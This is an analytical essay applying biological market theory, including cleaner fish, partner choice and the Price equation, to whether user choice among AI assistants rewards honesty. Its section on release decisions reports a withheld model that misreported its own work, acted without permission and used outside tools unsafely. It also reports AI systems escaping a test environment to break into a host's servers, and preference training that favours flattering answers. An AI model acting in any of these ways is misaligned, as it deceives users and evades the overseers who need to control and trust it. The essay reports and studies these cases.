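# User choice among AI assistants as a biological market for trustworthy behavior

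## Partner choice and biological markets

In a biological market, members of one class of organisms choose partners from another class, and those potential partners compete by offering more. The biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein formally modeled the idea in 1994, and researchers have since applied it to fish, monkeys, ants, plants and soil fungi. Its central mechanism is partner choice, which means favoring some partners over others and leaving a poor partner for a better one. Where individuals can do this easily, generous and reliable partners attract more interactions than stingy ones, so a generous partner can gain more than it gives up. If the same reasoning applies to AI assistants, people who choose among them could make honesty and reliability profitable for the companies that build them.

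### Why help a non-relative?

Natural selection favors traits that raise an individual's own reproductive success, or fitness. This can explain why animals help relatives. A gene that leads its bearer to feed a sibling can spread because the sibling probably carries a copy. Helping a stranger or a member of another species is harder to explain. The helper gives something up now with no guarantee of a return, and an individual that takes help without giving any should do better.

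For decades the leading explanation for cooperation was partner control, in which an individual stays with a partner and changes its behavior by punishing it or returning like for like. Robert Trivers proposed a version called reciprocal altruism in 1971, and Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton studied it in 1981 with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game is repeated, a player can sustain cooperation by cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move ("tit-for-tat"), because a partner who defects then meets defection in the next round.

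Noë (2016) reports in *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?* that most early examples of animals playing the repeated game failed under scrutiny, and that the first convincing one appeared only in 2008. Noë co-founded the rival theory, so this is one side's account. But the two-player models do take the pair as given, even though most animals that dislike a partner can look for another.

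Partner choice and partner control can coexist. Owners of neighboring territories usually cannot choose each other, so partner control describes their situation reasonably well. Noë allows that it also fits any pair whose members would both find it too burdensome to search for someone else.

### Noë and Hammerstein's model

*Biological Markets* (Noë and Hammerstein, 1994) uses two invented species to show the effect of adding a third player. A snake, the "boa constructor", builds a nest mound in the open desert and guards it against egg thieves. A "shadowbird" can breed only on such a mound, and its tail shades the snake's eggs from the sun. The snake raises two young with no bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. A bird with a place on the mound would lay six eggs if growing a tail took no resources, but a short tail reduces this by the equivalent of one egg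 and a long tail by three.

Suppose only one bird applies. The snake would prefer a long tail, but it does better with any bird than with none, so it accepts the bird even if its tail is short. The bird therefore grows a short tail and nets five eggs instead of three.

Now let two birds apply for the one place. They grow their tails first, and then the snake takes the longer-tailed bird, or picks at random if the tails match. Each bird's expected payoff, in eggs, looks like this:

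| | Rival has a short tail | Rival has a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Bird grows a short tail | 2 | −1 |
| Bird grows a long tail | 3 | 0 |

Each bird does better with a long tail whatever the other does, so both grow one. They are in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, and the snake gets the benefit. Competition also reduces each bird's expected gain to zero, the same as that of a bird that never breeds.

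The full model has many traders on both sides. Members of class A hold something of fixed value *x*. Members of class B offer something in return, which they can produce with low effort at cost *c*<sub>l</sub> or with high effort at cost *c*<sub>h</sub>. Suppose there are *R* members of B for each member of A, and all of them make a low effort. Each then has roughly a 1/*R* chance of a deal worth *x* − *c*<sub>l</sub>. A newcomer that makes a high effort gets a deal almost every time, worth *x* − *c*<sub>h</sub>. High effort pays once

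*R* > (*x* − *c*<sub>l</sub>) / (*x* − *c*<sub>h</sub>).

With *x* = 6 and costs of 1 and 3, the threshold is 5/3, or five candidates for every three places. A slight surplus of candidates changes nothing, because nearly everyone still finds a partner. Choosers can insist on the better offer only when the ratio exceeds the threshold, and in this sense exchange rates follow supply and demand.

The result depends on choosers being able to compare candidates easily. If choosers meet candidates one at a time and lose something with every rejection, a population in which choosers accept anything and candidates make little effort is stable over a very wide range of *R*. A demanding, high-effort population can also be stable, provided that choosers lose less by searching once more than they gain by getting a good offer instead of a poor one. Supply and demand then have little influence on which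 of the two arises. Choosiness is also useful only if candidates differ, so Noë and Hammerstein assume that effort occasionally goes wrong and that some variation in quality always remains.

They made two further restrictions. Nobody can take the goods by force or drive rivals away, so candidates can compete only by outbidding each other. Nobody can cheat by changing the offer after the deal, either. This fits some real cases well, such as a plant that cannot take back the food it has grown for the ants that guard it. But the second restriction is a serious limitation for questions about trust, because a chooser who can inspect the whole offer in advance has little need to trust anyone.

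Animals respond to supply and demand. Female scorpionflies, which receive a dead insect from each mate, reject males with small prey when many males are offering prey, but accept any prey when few are. Noë describes a "baby market" among chacma baboons, in which females groom a mother before she lets them handle her infant. Peter Henzi and Louise Barrett found that females groomed mothers less for this access when there were more infants in the group. In an experiment by Noë's group, a low-ranking vervet monkey became the only one able to open a container of apple for the whole troop, and the grooming she received rose sharply relative to the grooming she gave. When the experimenters gave a second monkey the same ability, the first lost about half of that gain within a few trials.

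Noë compares biological markets with human ones cautiously, because animals have no binding contracts, no police and no common currency; a fish's fitness can't be converted into an ant's. Theory can therefore predict which way an exchange rate will move, but hardly its level. The closest human parallel is face-to-face barter, and Noë sees little sense in comparing biological markets with the global trade in shares. In both human and biological markets, however, finding and assessing a partner takes time and energy, which economists count among transaction costs, and candidates advertise themselves, sometimes falsely.

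### The cleaner wrasse and its clients

The cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, called clients. Each wrasse keeps to a cleaning station of a few cubic meters and may have more than 2,000 interactions a day. Removing parasites benefits both fish, but the wrasse prefers to eat the mucus that protects the client's skin. Clients jolt when a cleaner bites off mucus, so an observer can estimate how often it cheats by counting jolts.

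Some client species, called visitors, range over several cleaning stations and can choose among cleaners. Others, called residents, live in small territories with access to only one station, which makes them a natural comparison group.

Redouan Bshary watched both kinds of client at Ras Mohammed National Park in Egypt. Bshary and Noë (2003), in a chapter also titled *Biological Markets*, report that when a visitor and a resident asked for cleaning at the same time, the cleaner served the visitor first in 65 of 66 cases. Cleaners left a resident to serve a visitor 51 times and left a visitor to serve a resident once. Size does not explain this, since the visitor was the smaller fish in many of these cases. Visitors also chose among stations. Thirteen long-nosed parrotfish, each followed for up to two hours, typically returned to the same station 60% of the time after a cleaning, but their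 typical return rate was zero after a cleaner had ignored them for another client.

Visitors might still have offered cleaner fish better food, for example by carrying more parasites. Bshary and Grutter (2002), in *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force*, removed this difference in the laboratory. They offered 12 wild-caught cleaners two plastic plates with equal specks of prawn. The experimenters withdrew the "visitor" plate if the fish started on the other one, while the "resident" plate stayed in place. The cleaners showed no preference in the first session of five trials, but in the second, 10 of the 12 went first to the visitor plate in most trials. The next day the experimenters swapped the plates' roles, and after one session of confusion, 11 of the 12 had switched their preference. Because the food was equal, the cleaners must have learned their preference from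 whether each plate was withdrawn or stayed.

Clients that can choose among partners have a much clearer advantage in getting priority in the queue than in avoiding being bitten, though both are part of good service.

After a cleaner bit them, parrotfish went elsewhere for their next cleaning about 90% of the time, but after a peaceful visit they returned 65% of the time. Resident clients have nowhere else to go, so they chase the cleaner instead. They did this after more than 60% of cheats, and it worked. On the same client's next visit, the typical jolt rate was zero per 100 seconds, compared with an average of about five. Market theory predicted that residents would be bitten more than visitors. They were in the raw figures, but the difference was not significant when Bshary compared residents and visitors of similar size. Noë's 2016 paper states that visitors of the same size suffer fewer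 bites, but both papers he wrote with Bshary, who collected the data, report otherwise. Predatory clients, which could eat the cleaner, hardly jolted at all, whether or not they had a choice of stations.

Client fish that could leave for another cleaner restrained cheating about as well as those that punished it, but less well than those that could eat the cleaner. Clients had to chase cheating cleaners only when they couldn't switch to another.

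A visitor's freedom to end the encounter also matters. Bshary and Noë, in *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics* (2023), describe a slow-swimming pufferfish that jolted at almost every touch from an adult cleaner, which suggests that the cleaners were simply feeding on it. In the earlier observations, fish that arrived in large schools jolted about 20 times per 100 seconds, compared with about five for fish of the same species that came alone. This is probably because a fish in a school stays as long as the school does, even if it is bitten.

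Clients also learn by watching. Arriving clients almost always invited the cleaner to inspect them if they had seen the previous interaction end well, but typically did so only 15% of the time if they had seen it end in a chase or a sudden exit. Cleaners behaved better in front of visitors. In 15 of the 16 species checked, the current client jolted less when more visitors were looking on, but the pattern held in only 9 of 14 species when the onlookers were residents. Science News' *Fishy Reputations* reports similar results from laboratory tests, in which clients preferred cleaners they had seen working attentively.

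In their 2023 review, Bshary and Noë disagree over whether a mucus bite counts as cheating. Bshary calls any such bite cheating, while Noë would reserve the word for taking more than the going rate, because he thinks some mucus may be part of what a client gives in exchange for cleaning.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the simple market picture comes from a field experiment reported in *Marine Cleaning Mutualism Defies Standard Logic of Supply and Demand* (Triki, Li Richter and colleagues, 2022). The researchers removed 31 cleaners, just under half the population, from one Australian reef and left a neighboring reef alone. With cleaners scarce, those remaining should have been able to cheat more. After a month, their clients jolted no more than before, and the cleaners gave them no less of the fin massage used to placate clients. The experiment was small, with 45 cleaners observed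 and one reef per condition, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Hunger may be part of the explanation. A cleaner with more clients eats better, and in *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging behavior*, Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2025) found that well-fed cleaners bit real clients less, both on the reef and in three laboratory experiments. A well-fed fish gains little from another mouthful of mucus and still risks being chased or losing a client. But in tests with food on plates, well-fed cleaners went for the forbidden food more readily than hungry ones when the permitted food was poor enough. A seller's market therefore doesn't necessarily worsen service, and predicting its effect requires some knowledge of what the sellers want.

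### Competitive altruism and its limits

Gilbert Roberts proposed in 1998 that individuals compete to appear more generous than their rivals because observers prefer more generous partners, an idea known as competitive altruism. *Strategies for cooperation in biological markets, especially for humans* (Barclay, 2013) describes a person's market value as depending on how much they can benefit others and how willing they are to do so. Since choosers compare candidates, people benefit from being more generous than their rivals. This can lead them to help when nobody needs it, or to save their giving for when it will benefit them most. It also gives them a reason to disparage other people's good deeds, which raises their own standing without helping anyone.

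The qualities people compete on depend on which ones vary. *Biological market theory in the social sciences*, a bibliography with Noë's comments, includes a 2025 paper by Kawamura and Barclay whose title reports that people choose partners on wealth or on generosity "based on whichever is more variable". If all candidates are equally generous, people have no reason to choose between them on generosity.

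In this kind of competition, any level of generosity seems to give rivals a reason to offer slightly more. *Why cooperation is not running away* (Geoffroy, Baumard and André, 2019) examines where this escalation ends. In its first model, the easier it is to change partners, the further the escalation goes. When individuals lose nothing by changing partners, they end up giving so much that they are no better off than they would be alone. The shadowbirds' zero payoff is a small-scale example of the same result.

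Their second model changes one assumption by letting individuals adjust how choosy they are to how much they give. Generous individuals hold out for generous partners and stingy ones accept each other, so partners give similar amounts. An individual that raises its own contribution is then in effect choosing a level for both members of the pair, and the best level is the one that gives such a pair the largest net gain.

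Suppose that giving help at level *h* raises the partner's payoff by *h* and reduces the giver's payoff by *h*²/2. When two individuals help each other at the same level, each nets *h* − *h*²/2. Free partner choice of the first kind drives helping up toward 2, where this net gain falls to zero, while the second kind brings it to 1, where the gain is largest.

Other factors also limit partner choice. A reviewer who recommended Geoffroy and colleagues' paper pointed out that cooperative individuals spend more of their time already paired, so the partners available at any moment are worse than average and leaving is less attractive. Noë and Hammerstein describe another limit in bushcrickets, whose males give females a nutritious packet at mating. A bigger packet takes longer to produce, so fewer males are ready to mate at any one time and females can't be as choosy.

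### Partner choice and human fairness

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued in *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013) that partner choice shaped the human sense of fairness. Their argument starts from outside options, meaning what each person would get by leaving their current partner. People who keep too much of a joint gain lose partners to those who offer a better split, while people who give away too much keep their partners but do worse than necessary. If people have roughly equal options elsewhere, only a split that rewards each according to contribution survives both pressures. Over many generations, they argue, this selected for people who care about fair division for its own sake. Someone who merely calculates when it is safe to take advantage of others will sometimes miscalculate, and being caught once can destroy a reputation that took years to build.

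Whether partner choice leads to fair division depends heavily on whether partners have equally good outside options. The snake in Noë and Hammerstein's example takes nearly everything because birds are plentiful and mounds are scarce, and this is also a result of partner choice. André and Baumard have responded with further models, including one with Stéphane Debove in 2015 in which equal division evolves even between unequal partners. These models show that partner choice could have produced human fairness, but whether it did is a historical question, and there are other possible explanations. Noë, who is skeptical of group-level explanations in general, accepts that competition between groups can be a major force where culture shapes cooperation, as it does throughout human societies.

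### Honest signals

Choosers often have to commit before they can inspect what they will get. A bee can see a flower's petals from a distance but has to land to find out whether there is nectar. Candidates therefore benefit from looking good, whether or not they are. If anyone could copy a display without effort or risk, choosers would soon learn nothing from it. An honest signal is a display that stays informative because faking it does the faker more harm than good.

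Noë and Hammerstein discuss the example of purple martins, which are North American swallows. An older male with spare nest holes lets a younger pair move in, fathers some of their chicks and leaves the pair to raise them. He risks the younger male trying to take over. Older males prefer younger males in dull juvenile plumage, which a yearling cannot change in mid-season and which makes him unattractive to females. A strong rival who used this plumage to get in would hold a territory but be unable to attract a mate to it.

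Choosers can sometimes force partners that advertise falsely to provide a real benefit. The caterpillars of some butterflies give ants a sugary fluid, and the ants protect them. Noë and Hammerstein think the relationship probably began as deception, with the caterpillars secreting chemicals that pacified or manipulated the ants and giving nothing in return. Ants in close contact with the caterpillars then probably forced them to start providing food, although the caterpillars still secrete the chemicals.

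## The argument that user choice will make AI trustworthy

A person who catches an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, making things up can switch to a competing one. If enough people switch, the provider loses subscribers and has a reason to train the next version differently. The provider is the company that trains and sells the assistant, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. An assistant is trustworthy if it is actually reliable and honest, and merely trusted if people believe it is.

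### Who has made the argument

Some writers have applied the biology of cooperation to AI, while others appeal only to markets. In an August 2019 blog post, *Cooperation is the Central Issue of our Time*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro wrote that partner choice, partner switching and the punishment of cheaters seem to underlie many kinds of cooperation. Omohundro thought the same mechanisms apply to business, politics and, increasingly, AI. He offered these preliminary thoughts to introduce a review of the biology, and wished for a precise mathematical theory and simulations that could guide policy. He did not specify who would choose whom in the AI case, and gave punishment as much weight as choice.

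*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) assigns the roles more explicitly, treating a user and an artificial agent as players in a repeated game. The agent cooperates by being honest, reliable and transparent. For example, a virtual sales agent cooperates by recommending products that match what the customer wants. The user can cooperate by continuing to use the agent, which saves the seller the work of answering enquiries. Conflict arises because designers give the agent goals that may differ from the user's. A game between one user and one agent is closer to partner control than to a market, since the user has no rival agent to turn to.

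*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022) relies on partner choice to measure which artificial agents people prefer. It lets people leave or refuse an interaction, and treats that decision as a stand-in for the decision to adopt an AI system. It also predicts that people's preferences will depend on how warm an agent seems, not just how well it performs. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) cites Noë and Hammerstein and lists partner choice among the conditions for lasting coexistence, along with repeated interaction, mutual gain and sanctions against exploitation. It cautions that AI is not literally another species, and that relationships that look cooperative can change when the incentives do.

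Anthropic's founders have made a purely commercial version of the argument. In TIME's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that the way Anthropic competes could start a "race to the top" on safety. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, talked about customers in a WIRED interview, *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly* (December 2025). "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she said, according to Briefly's summary of WIRED's report, *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compared being open about a model's flaws to a carmaker publishing crash tests.

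The remark is true, but nobody asks for a less safe car either, and people still buy one if it is cheap enough. The argument depends on how much customers will give up for safety. According to Briefly, more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Claude, but they could have picked it because it writes good code. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win over big business. If so, the customers who rewarded safety were firms buying for their staff, not individual users.

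Dario Amodei has also described safety as a burden. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he said in a podcast interview that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. Both statements can be true if safety work costs money now and earns it back later. But customers evidently weren't yet paying enough for safety to relieve the pressure.

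In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They do not go as far as claiming that choice makes AI honest, and they also propose shared safety standards.

### Who chooses, and what replaces offspring

In the simplest application of the theory, users are the choosers and assistants are the partners they choose among. Users give money, attention and data in return for answers and finished work. But the person using an assistant often didn't pick it, so a chooser is anyone whose selection decides which assistant gains revenue, use or training signal (the ratings and other feedback from which a model learns). Choosers therefore include an employer that buys licenses for its whole staff and a software company that builds one provider's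 model into its own product.

Assistants have no offspring, so the argument depends on a substitute for reproduction. The closest is revenue, which pays for the computing power and researchers that go into the next model. Free use can also matter, because conversations and ratings can become training material. Successor models keep some of the old model's traits because providers tend to reuse data and methods that worked. This inheritance is loose, since a provider can drop a trait from one version to the next or copy one from a competitor.

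Noë distinguishes two effects of partner choice. Over generations, it can change which inherited traits are common, which he and Bshary named market selection. Within an animal's lifetime, it can lead the animal to adjust its offer to current supply and demand. Noë expects market selection to be weak or hard to notice in many species, even those that respond strongly to supply and demand. Market selection may also be weak among AI companies, because a provider that starts losing customers can retrain its assistant within months, long before it goes out of business.

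### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike natural selection, providers can plan ahead. They can survey users, test a change on a small group and train for honesty before they lose any customers. They can also use the same tests to learn which signs of honesty win customers, and supply only those signs.

An AI assistant has little choice over its users. It can refuse a request, and its provider can close an account, but almost anyone who signs up gets served. Cleaner wrasse, by contrast, decide which client to serve first. Assistants can't turn users away to wait for more considerate ones, so the mechanism that keeps the level of help efficient in Geoffroy, Baumard and André's second model has no obvious counterpart in the market for assistants.

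One model also serves millions of people at once. A cleaner fish that loses a client loses a meal, but a provider loses very little when one user cancels a subscription. Users can therefore put pressure on a provider only by leaving in large numbers, and the provider then has to work out why they left. Because users don't have to queue for the most popular assistant, it could in principle take nearly the whole market and leave them with few alternatives.

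Noë and Hammerstein also assumed that nobody can change the offer after the deal is made. But AI providers can replace the model behind a product name during a customer's subscription, so a user may end up with a different model from the one they carefully chose.

### Three levels of selection

Customers choose between products, raters choose between answers during training, and providers choose which models to release. These choices can favor different traits.

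A customer who chooses between products gets each one's price, speed, coding skill, tone and honesty as a bundle, so they can leave a dishonest assistant only by giving up everything else it does well. The comparison with biological markets is most direct for this choice between products, because the customer can leave and the provider loses something when they do.

The choice between answers takes place in preference training, which means adjusting a model toward answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate higher. The provider starts with a model that can already write fluent text and has it produce two or more answers to the same question. A rater picks the better one. The rater may be a hired worker, a user who clicks on a thumbs-up, or another AI model following written guidelines. After collecting many such picks, the provider usually trains a separate "reward model" to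 predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score *r*, and in the standard version the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be picked, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. The provider then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Some methods do without the reward model and adjust the assistant directly from the picks.

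If this adjustment works perfectly, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>, where *r* is the answer's score and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. High-scoring answers become more common at the expense of others, just as animals with more offspring do. Suppose an assistant is at first equally likely to give a frank answer and a flattering one, the flattering answer scores half a point higher, and *β* is 1. After training, it will give the flattering one about 62% of the time.

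In preference training, no one leaves a partner. Raters compare answers one at a time, usually within minutes, and never live with the results. Someone might pick the flattering answer in every comparison but, after a year of bad advice, prefer to subscribe to the franker product. Preference training would then make the assistant more flattering even though the product market rewarded frankness.

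Before users can choose a model, its provider must decide whether to release it. OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The model had been due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. It was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026).

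But GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times it turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who described a trade-off between keeping a model within its assigned task and keeping it from giving up lazily when it meets an obstacle.

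Users had no part in this decision, because they never had the model. Many might have liked it, since a model that finishes more work unaided is attractive, and people who delegate work to avoid doing it will find it hard to detect a false report about that work. The provider can detect one much more easily. In writing about GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, OpenAI said it monitors complete records of what the model does, including its written reasoning. It also said a model must pass an alignment evaluation, which tests how well the model's behavior matches what people want from it, before staff can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for internal use and for public release.

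OpenAI's reason for holding the model back is harder to establish. Perhaps it expected customers to be angry when they discovered the deception, in which case user choice had an effect before anyone exercised it. But the company had other reasons to be careful. In July it had disclosed that some of its AI systems had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Jain spoke of "an extremely high bar" for models that reach users, which fits either explanation.

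Some people would rather rely on AI companies than on users to make AI trustworthy. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in a 2023 interview republished by 21st Century Chronicle that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it". This works only if companies recognize the danger in time and are willing to forgo the revenue. OpenAI did both with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it still had a recent model to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before. Kate Devlin of King's College London, quoted by Sunil, objected that technology companies, not regulators, still decide what is safe and trustworthy.

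### Six premises

For choice between products to make assistants trustworthy, six things have to be true, at least to a fair degree.

1. Users can leave. They need another assistant worth moving to, and moving must not take so much time, money or stored history that they put up with bad service instead (see "Whether users can leave an assistant").
2. Users can tell trustworthy assistants from others. A client fish feels a bite at once, but a person may rely on a wrong answer for months without finding out (see "What users can and cannot tell about an assistant").
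3. Users prefer the trustworthy ones. Someone may know perfectly well which assistant is more honest and still choose the one that is faster, cheaper or more agreeable (see "Whether people pick the more trustworthy assistant" and "Sycophancy as a trait that users select").
4. What users prefer is good for them. A student may want an assistant that reliably does all the homework and is honest about having done it, and learn nothing (see "The difference between what choosers prefer and what is good for them").
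5. Providers respond by improving real conduct and not only its appearance. A company that loses customers over false answers can make the answers more accurate, or it can make them sound more careful (see "Optimizing assistants for approval and engagement"). Theorists have also worked out conditions under which competition between providers helps users (see "What formal models say about competition between AI providers").
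6. Users are the customers whose choice pays. If an employer, a software company or an advertiser supplies the money, the provider has reason to please them first (see "Companies that choose assistants for other people" and "Advertisers as paying customers").

The biological theory combines some of these conditions into one. Noë writes that partner choice selects against cheaters as a side effect when choosers can distinguish partners by the net gain they get from each. Such a chooser can tell good partners from bad and wants the ones that are good for it. Client fish come reasonably close to meeting this condition, because the bite is itself the harm. Users of AI may not meet it, because an answer that feels helpful can leave them worse off.

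Noë also observes that market selection is especially hard to detect when mate choice opposes it, as with the dull plumage of young purple martins. An assistant may face a similar conflict when it has to satisfy both those who pay for it and those who use it, such as an employer and its employees, or an advertiser and a reader. Its behavior may not be what either would have chosen alone.

### Adding up selection and tuning

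Users moving between assistants and providers changing those assistants both affect how trustworthy the average assistant is. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates the two effects:

change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean *w* + E(*w* × change in *z*) / mean *w*

Here *z* is an assistant's trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1. The growth factor *w* is its use at the end of a period divided by its use at the start. Cov(*w*, *z*) is their covariance, which is positive if more trustworthy assistants grow faster and negative if they grow more slowly. E is an average across assistants, weighted by their share of use at the start. The first term on the right is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes within each assistant.

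In an illustration with invented numbers, three assistants start with equal shares of use, and each provider's tuning lowers its assistant's trustworthiness by 0.05 during the period.

| Assistant | Trustworthiness at start | Growth factor | Share of use at end | Trustworthiness at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.2 | 40% | 0.85 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 33% | 0.55 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 27% | 0.25 |

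Mean trustworthiness starts at 0.6 and the mean growth factor is 1. The mean of *w* times *z* is (1.08 + 0.60 + 0.24) / 3 = 0.64. Subtracting the product of the two means, 0.60, gives a covariance of 0.04, which is how much selection raises average trustworthiness. Tuning lowers it by 0.05, so the average falls by 0.01, to 0.59, even though users moved toward the most trustworthy assistant as the argument predicts.

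The effect of selection depends on which premise fails. If users can't leave, or can't tell the assistants apart, growth is unrelated to trustworthiness, so the covariance is zero and only tuning changes average trustworthiness. If users prefer the less trustworthy assistants, selection lowers the average. For example, swapping the growth factors of A and C turns the gain of 0.04 into a loss of 0.04, and the average falls by 0.09 in total.

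Tuning could equally well improve the assistants. If the providers of B and C saw customers leaving for A and made their assistants more honest, and A's provider did the same to stay ahead, a gain of 0.05 each would raise the average by 0.09. Of that, 0.05 would come from the providers' changes and 0.04 from users switching. Tuning by preference training could instead make assistants less honest, if raters reward flattery. The Price equation also applies to preference training, with answers in place of assistants and *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup> in place of the growth factor.

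The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever the causes are. A positive covariance doesn't prove that users chose an assistant for its honesty. If the most capable assistant were also the most honest, it could grow fastest among users who cared only about capability. The result also depends on whether growth is measured by use or by revenue. If it is measured by revenue, a few large corporate contracts could outweigh the choices of millions of people with free accounts.

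Switching among existing assistants also can't raise average trustworthiness above that of the best assistant, which is 0.9 in the example, so it can add at most 0.3. Tuning has no such limit, and if it removes 0.05 per period, it cancels that gain in six periods. Even if every user had moved to assistant A by then, A would be no more trustworthy than the average assistant was at the start.

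## Whether users can leave an assistant

Being choosy is worthwhile only if better partners are common enough to find and searching for them takes little effort. The first premise, that users can leave, therefore depends on how good their alternatives are and on what they would lose in time, money, stored history or habit by changing assistants.

### When leaving pays

Biologists have found little sign of partner choice in animals that hunt in groups. *Nothing better to do?* (Ecoffet, Bredeche and André, 2021) looks for the reason by simulating 100 individuals that feed on scattered patches of food, each ideally shared by two. At every step, each individual scores all the patches by how crowded they are and how cooperative the individuals there have been. It then moves to the patch with the highest score or stays where it is. It can't adjust its own cooperation to its partners' behavior,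 so partner control plays no role.

If an individual invests *x* in the joint effort and its partner invests *y*, the individual's payoff is 5*x* + 5*y* − *x*²/2. Whatever its partner does, the individual does best by investing 5, but the pair does best if both invest 10. Two selfish partners get 37.5 each, and two cooperative ones get 50 each. Adding a third individual who behaves the same way reduces everyone's payoff by 39%.

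After 1,500 generations, cooperation had evolved only in simulations with at least 50 patches, enough for every pair to have its own. With fewer patches, individuals crowded onto whatever patches were available "for want of anything better to do", whether or not those already there were cooperative. Each arrival made the others worse off, so nobody benefited from attracting partners. Increasing the penalty for moving also reduced cooperation, because leaving a selfish partner was no longer worthwhile.

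The crowding part of the model applies poorly to AI, since a provider usually wants another paying customer. Ecoffet and colleagues expect partner choice to work more easily where the partner is itself the resource, as with cleaner fish and their clients, and the market for assistants is closer to that case. But the other two conditions still apply, so if users have few good alternatives or find it hard to switch, they will stay with a mediocre assistant, and its provider will gain little by improving it.

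Switching costs can let a provider keep a user even when a rival assistant is better. For a rough calculation, suppose the rival would be worth *d* dollars a month more to a user who expects to use it for *T* months, and moving costs the user the equivalent of *S* dollars. The user gains by leaving only if *d* × *T* is greater than *S*. If *S* is $60 and *T* is 12, the current assistant can be worth up to $5 a month less than its rival and still keep the user. Within that margin, its provider could charge more or be less careful about accuracy without losing the user.

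### What card payments show

The best evidence on whether people leave comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from October. The economists analyzed 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million US consumers between January 2021 and April 2026, and identified payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, reports that the data came from the payments company Fiserv. The main analysis kept only the months in which a consumer made at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million people. Vincent Yao, a co-author, is a paid consultant to Fiserv and says the company did not direct the study.

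In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers were paying for at least one of the four services. OpenAI had 2.4% and Anthropic 0.5%, and nearly all paying users were on basic plans of $30 a month or less.

After a year, 20% to 45% of these customers were still subscribed, depending on the provider, a lower share than for many other subscription products. *Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026), a news summary of the paper, gives one-year figures of about 45% for OpenAI and 30% for Anthropic, compared with roughly 70% for Netflix and Spotify.

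Egan and colleagues also found that switching between providers rose around major model releases. Paying for several services at once, which economists call multihoming, was common but became less so as each provider's models became more capable.

A person might pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because they like AI in general, or because each is more useful alongside the other. The economists followed the same people over time and used a statistical model to separate these explanations. They found that people differ a lot in how much they value AI but have much weaker preferences for particular providers. Customers increasingly treat the services as substitutes, so a second one adds less for someone who already has one. This supports the first premise, because it means most paying users have an alternative nearly as good as the service they use now.

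The decline in multihoming has a drawback, though, because someone who pays for two assistants can ask both the same question and notice when one makes something up. Someone who has only one must look for a comparison, although free versions make this easy enough for anyone who thinks of it.

Low retention rates also overstate how many people leave for a rival. The card data exclude free use and employer-paid accounts, so a person who cancels a ChatGPT subscription but keeps using the free version looks the same as one who moves to free Gemini. Nordqvist points out that others may come back after a break or start paying through another channel.

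Another study, summarized by the Robert H. Smith School of Business, examined worldwide app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It found that major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, and it found little evidence that the leading assistants took users from each other. This is compatible with the card study, because people can add a second app for free and keep the first, while a second subscription costs another $20 a month. People seem to try new assistants readily and to choose between them mainly when they have to pay.

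### Are subscriptions getting "stickier"?

PNC, a large US bank, analyzed its customers' card payments and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Its *Consumer Health Check* (2026) for April reports that 2% of PNC households pay for a generative AI subscription and that these subscriptions are "getting stickier". Households paying in March 2026 had done so for an average of 6.7 consecutive months, up from 4.9 two years earlier. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* covered the finding under the heading "Not a lot of churn".

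Egan and colleagues measured how many people who subscribed to a provider were still paying it a year later, whereas PNC measured how long currently paying households had been paying. Households that quit quickly soon drop out of PNC's average, while those that stay are counted every month.

This difference can be large. Suppose 100 new households subscribe every month, and 70 of them quit after one month while 30 stay for two years. Only 30% of new subscribers are still paying after a year. But in any given month, 720 of the 790 paying households are long-term subscribers, and the average household has been paying for more than 11 months.

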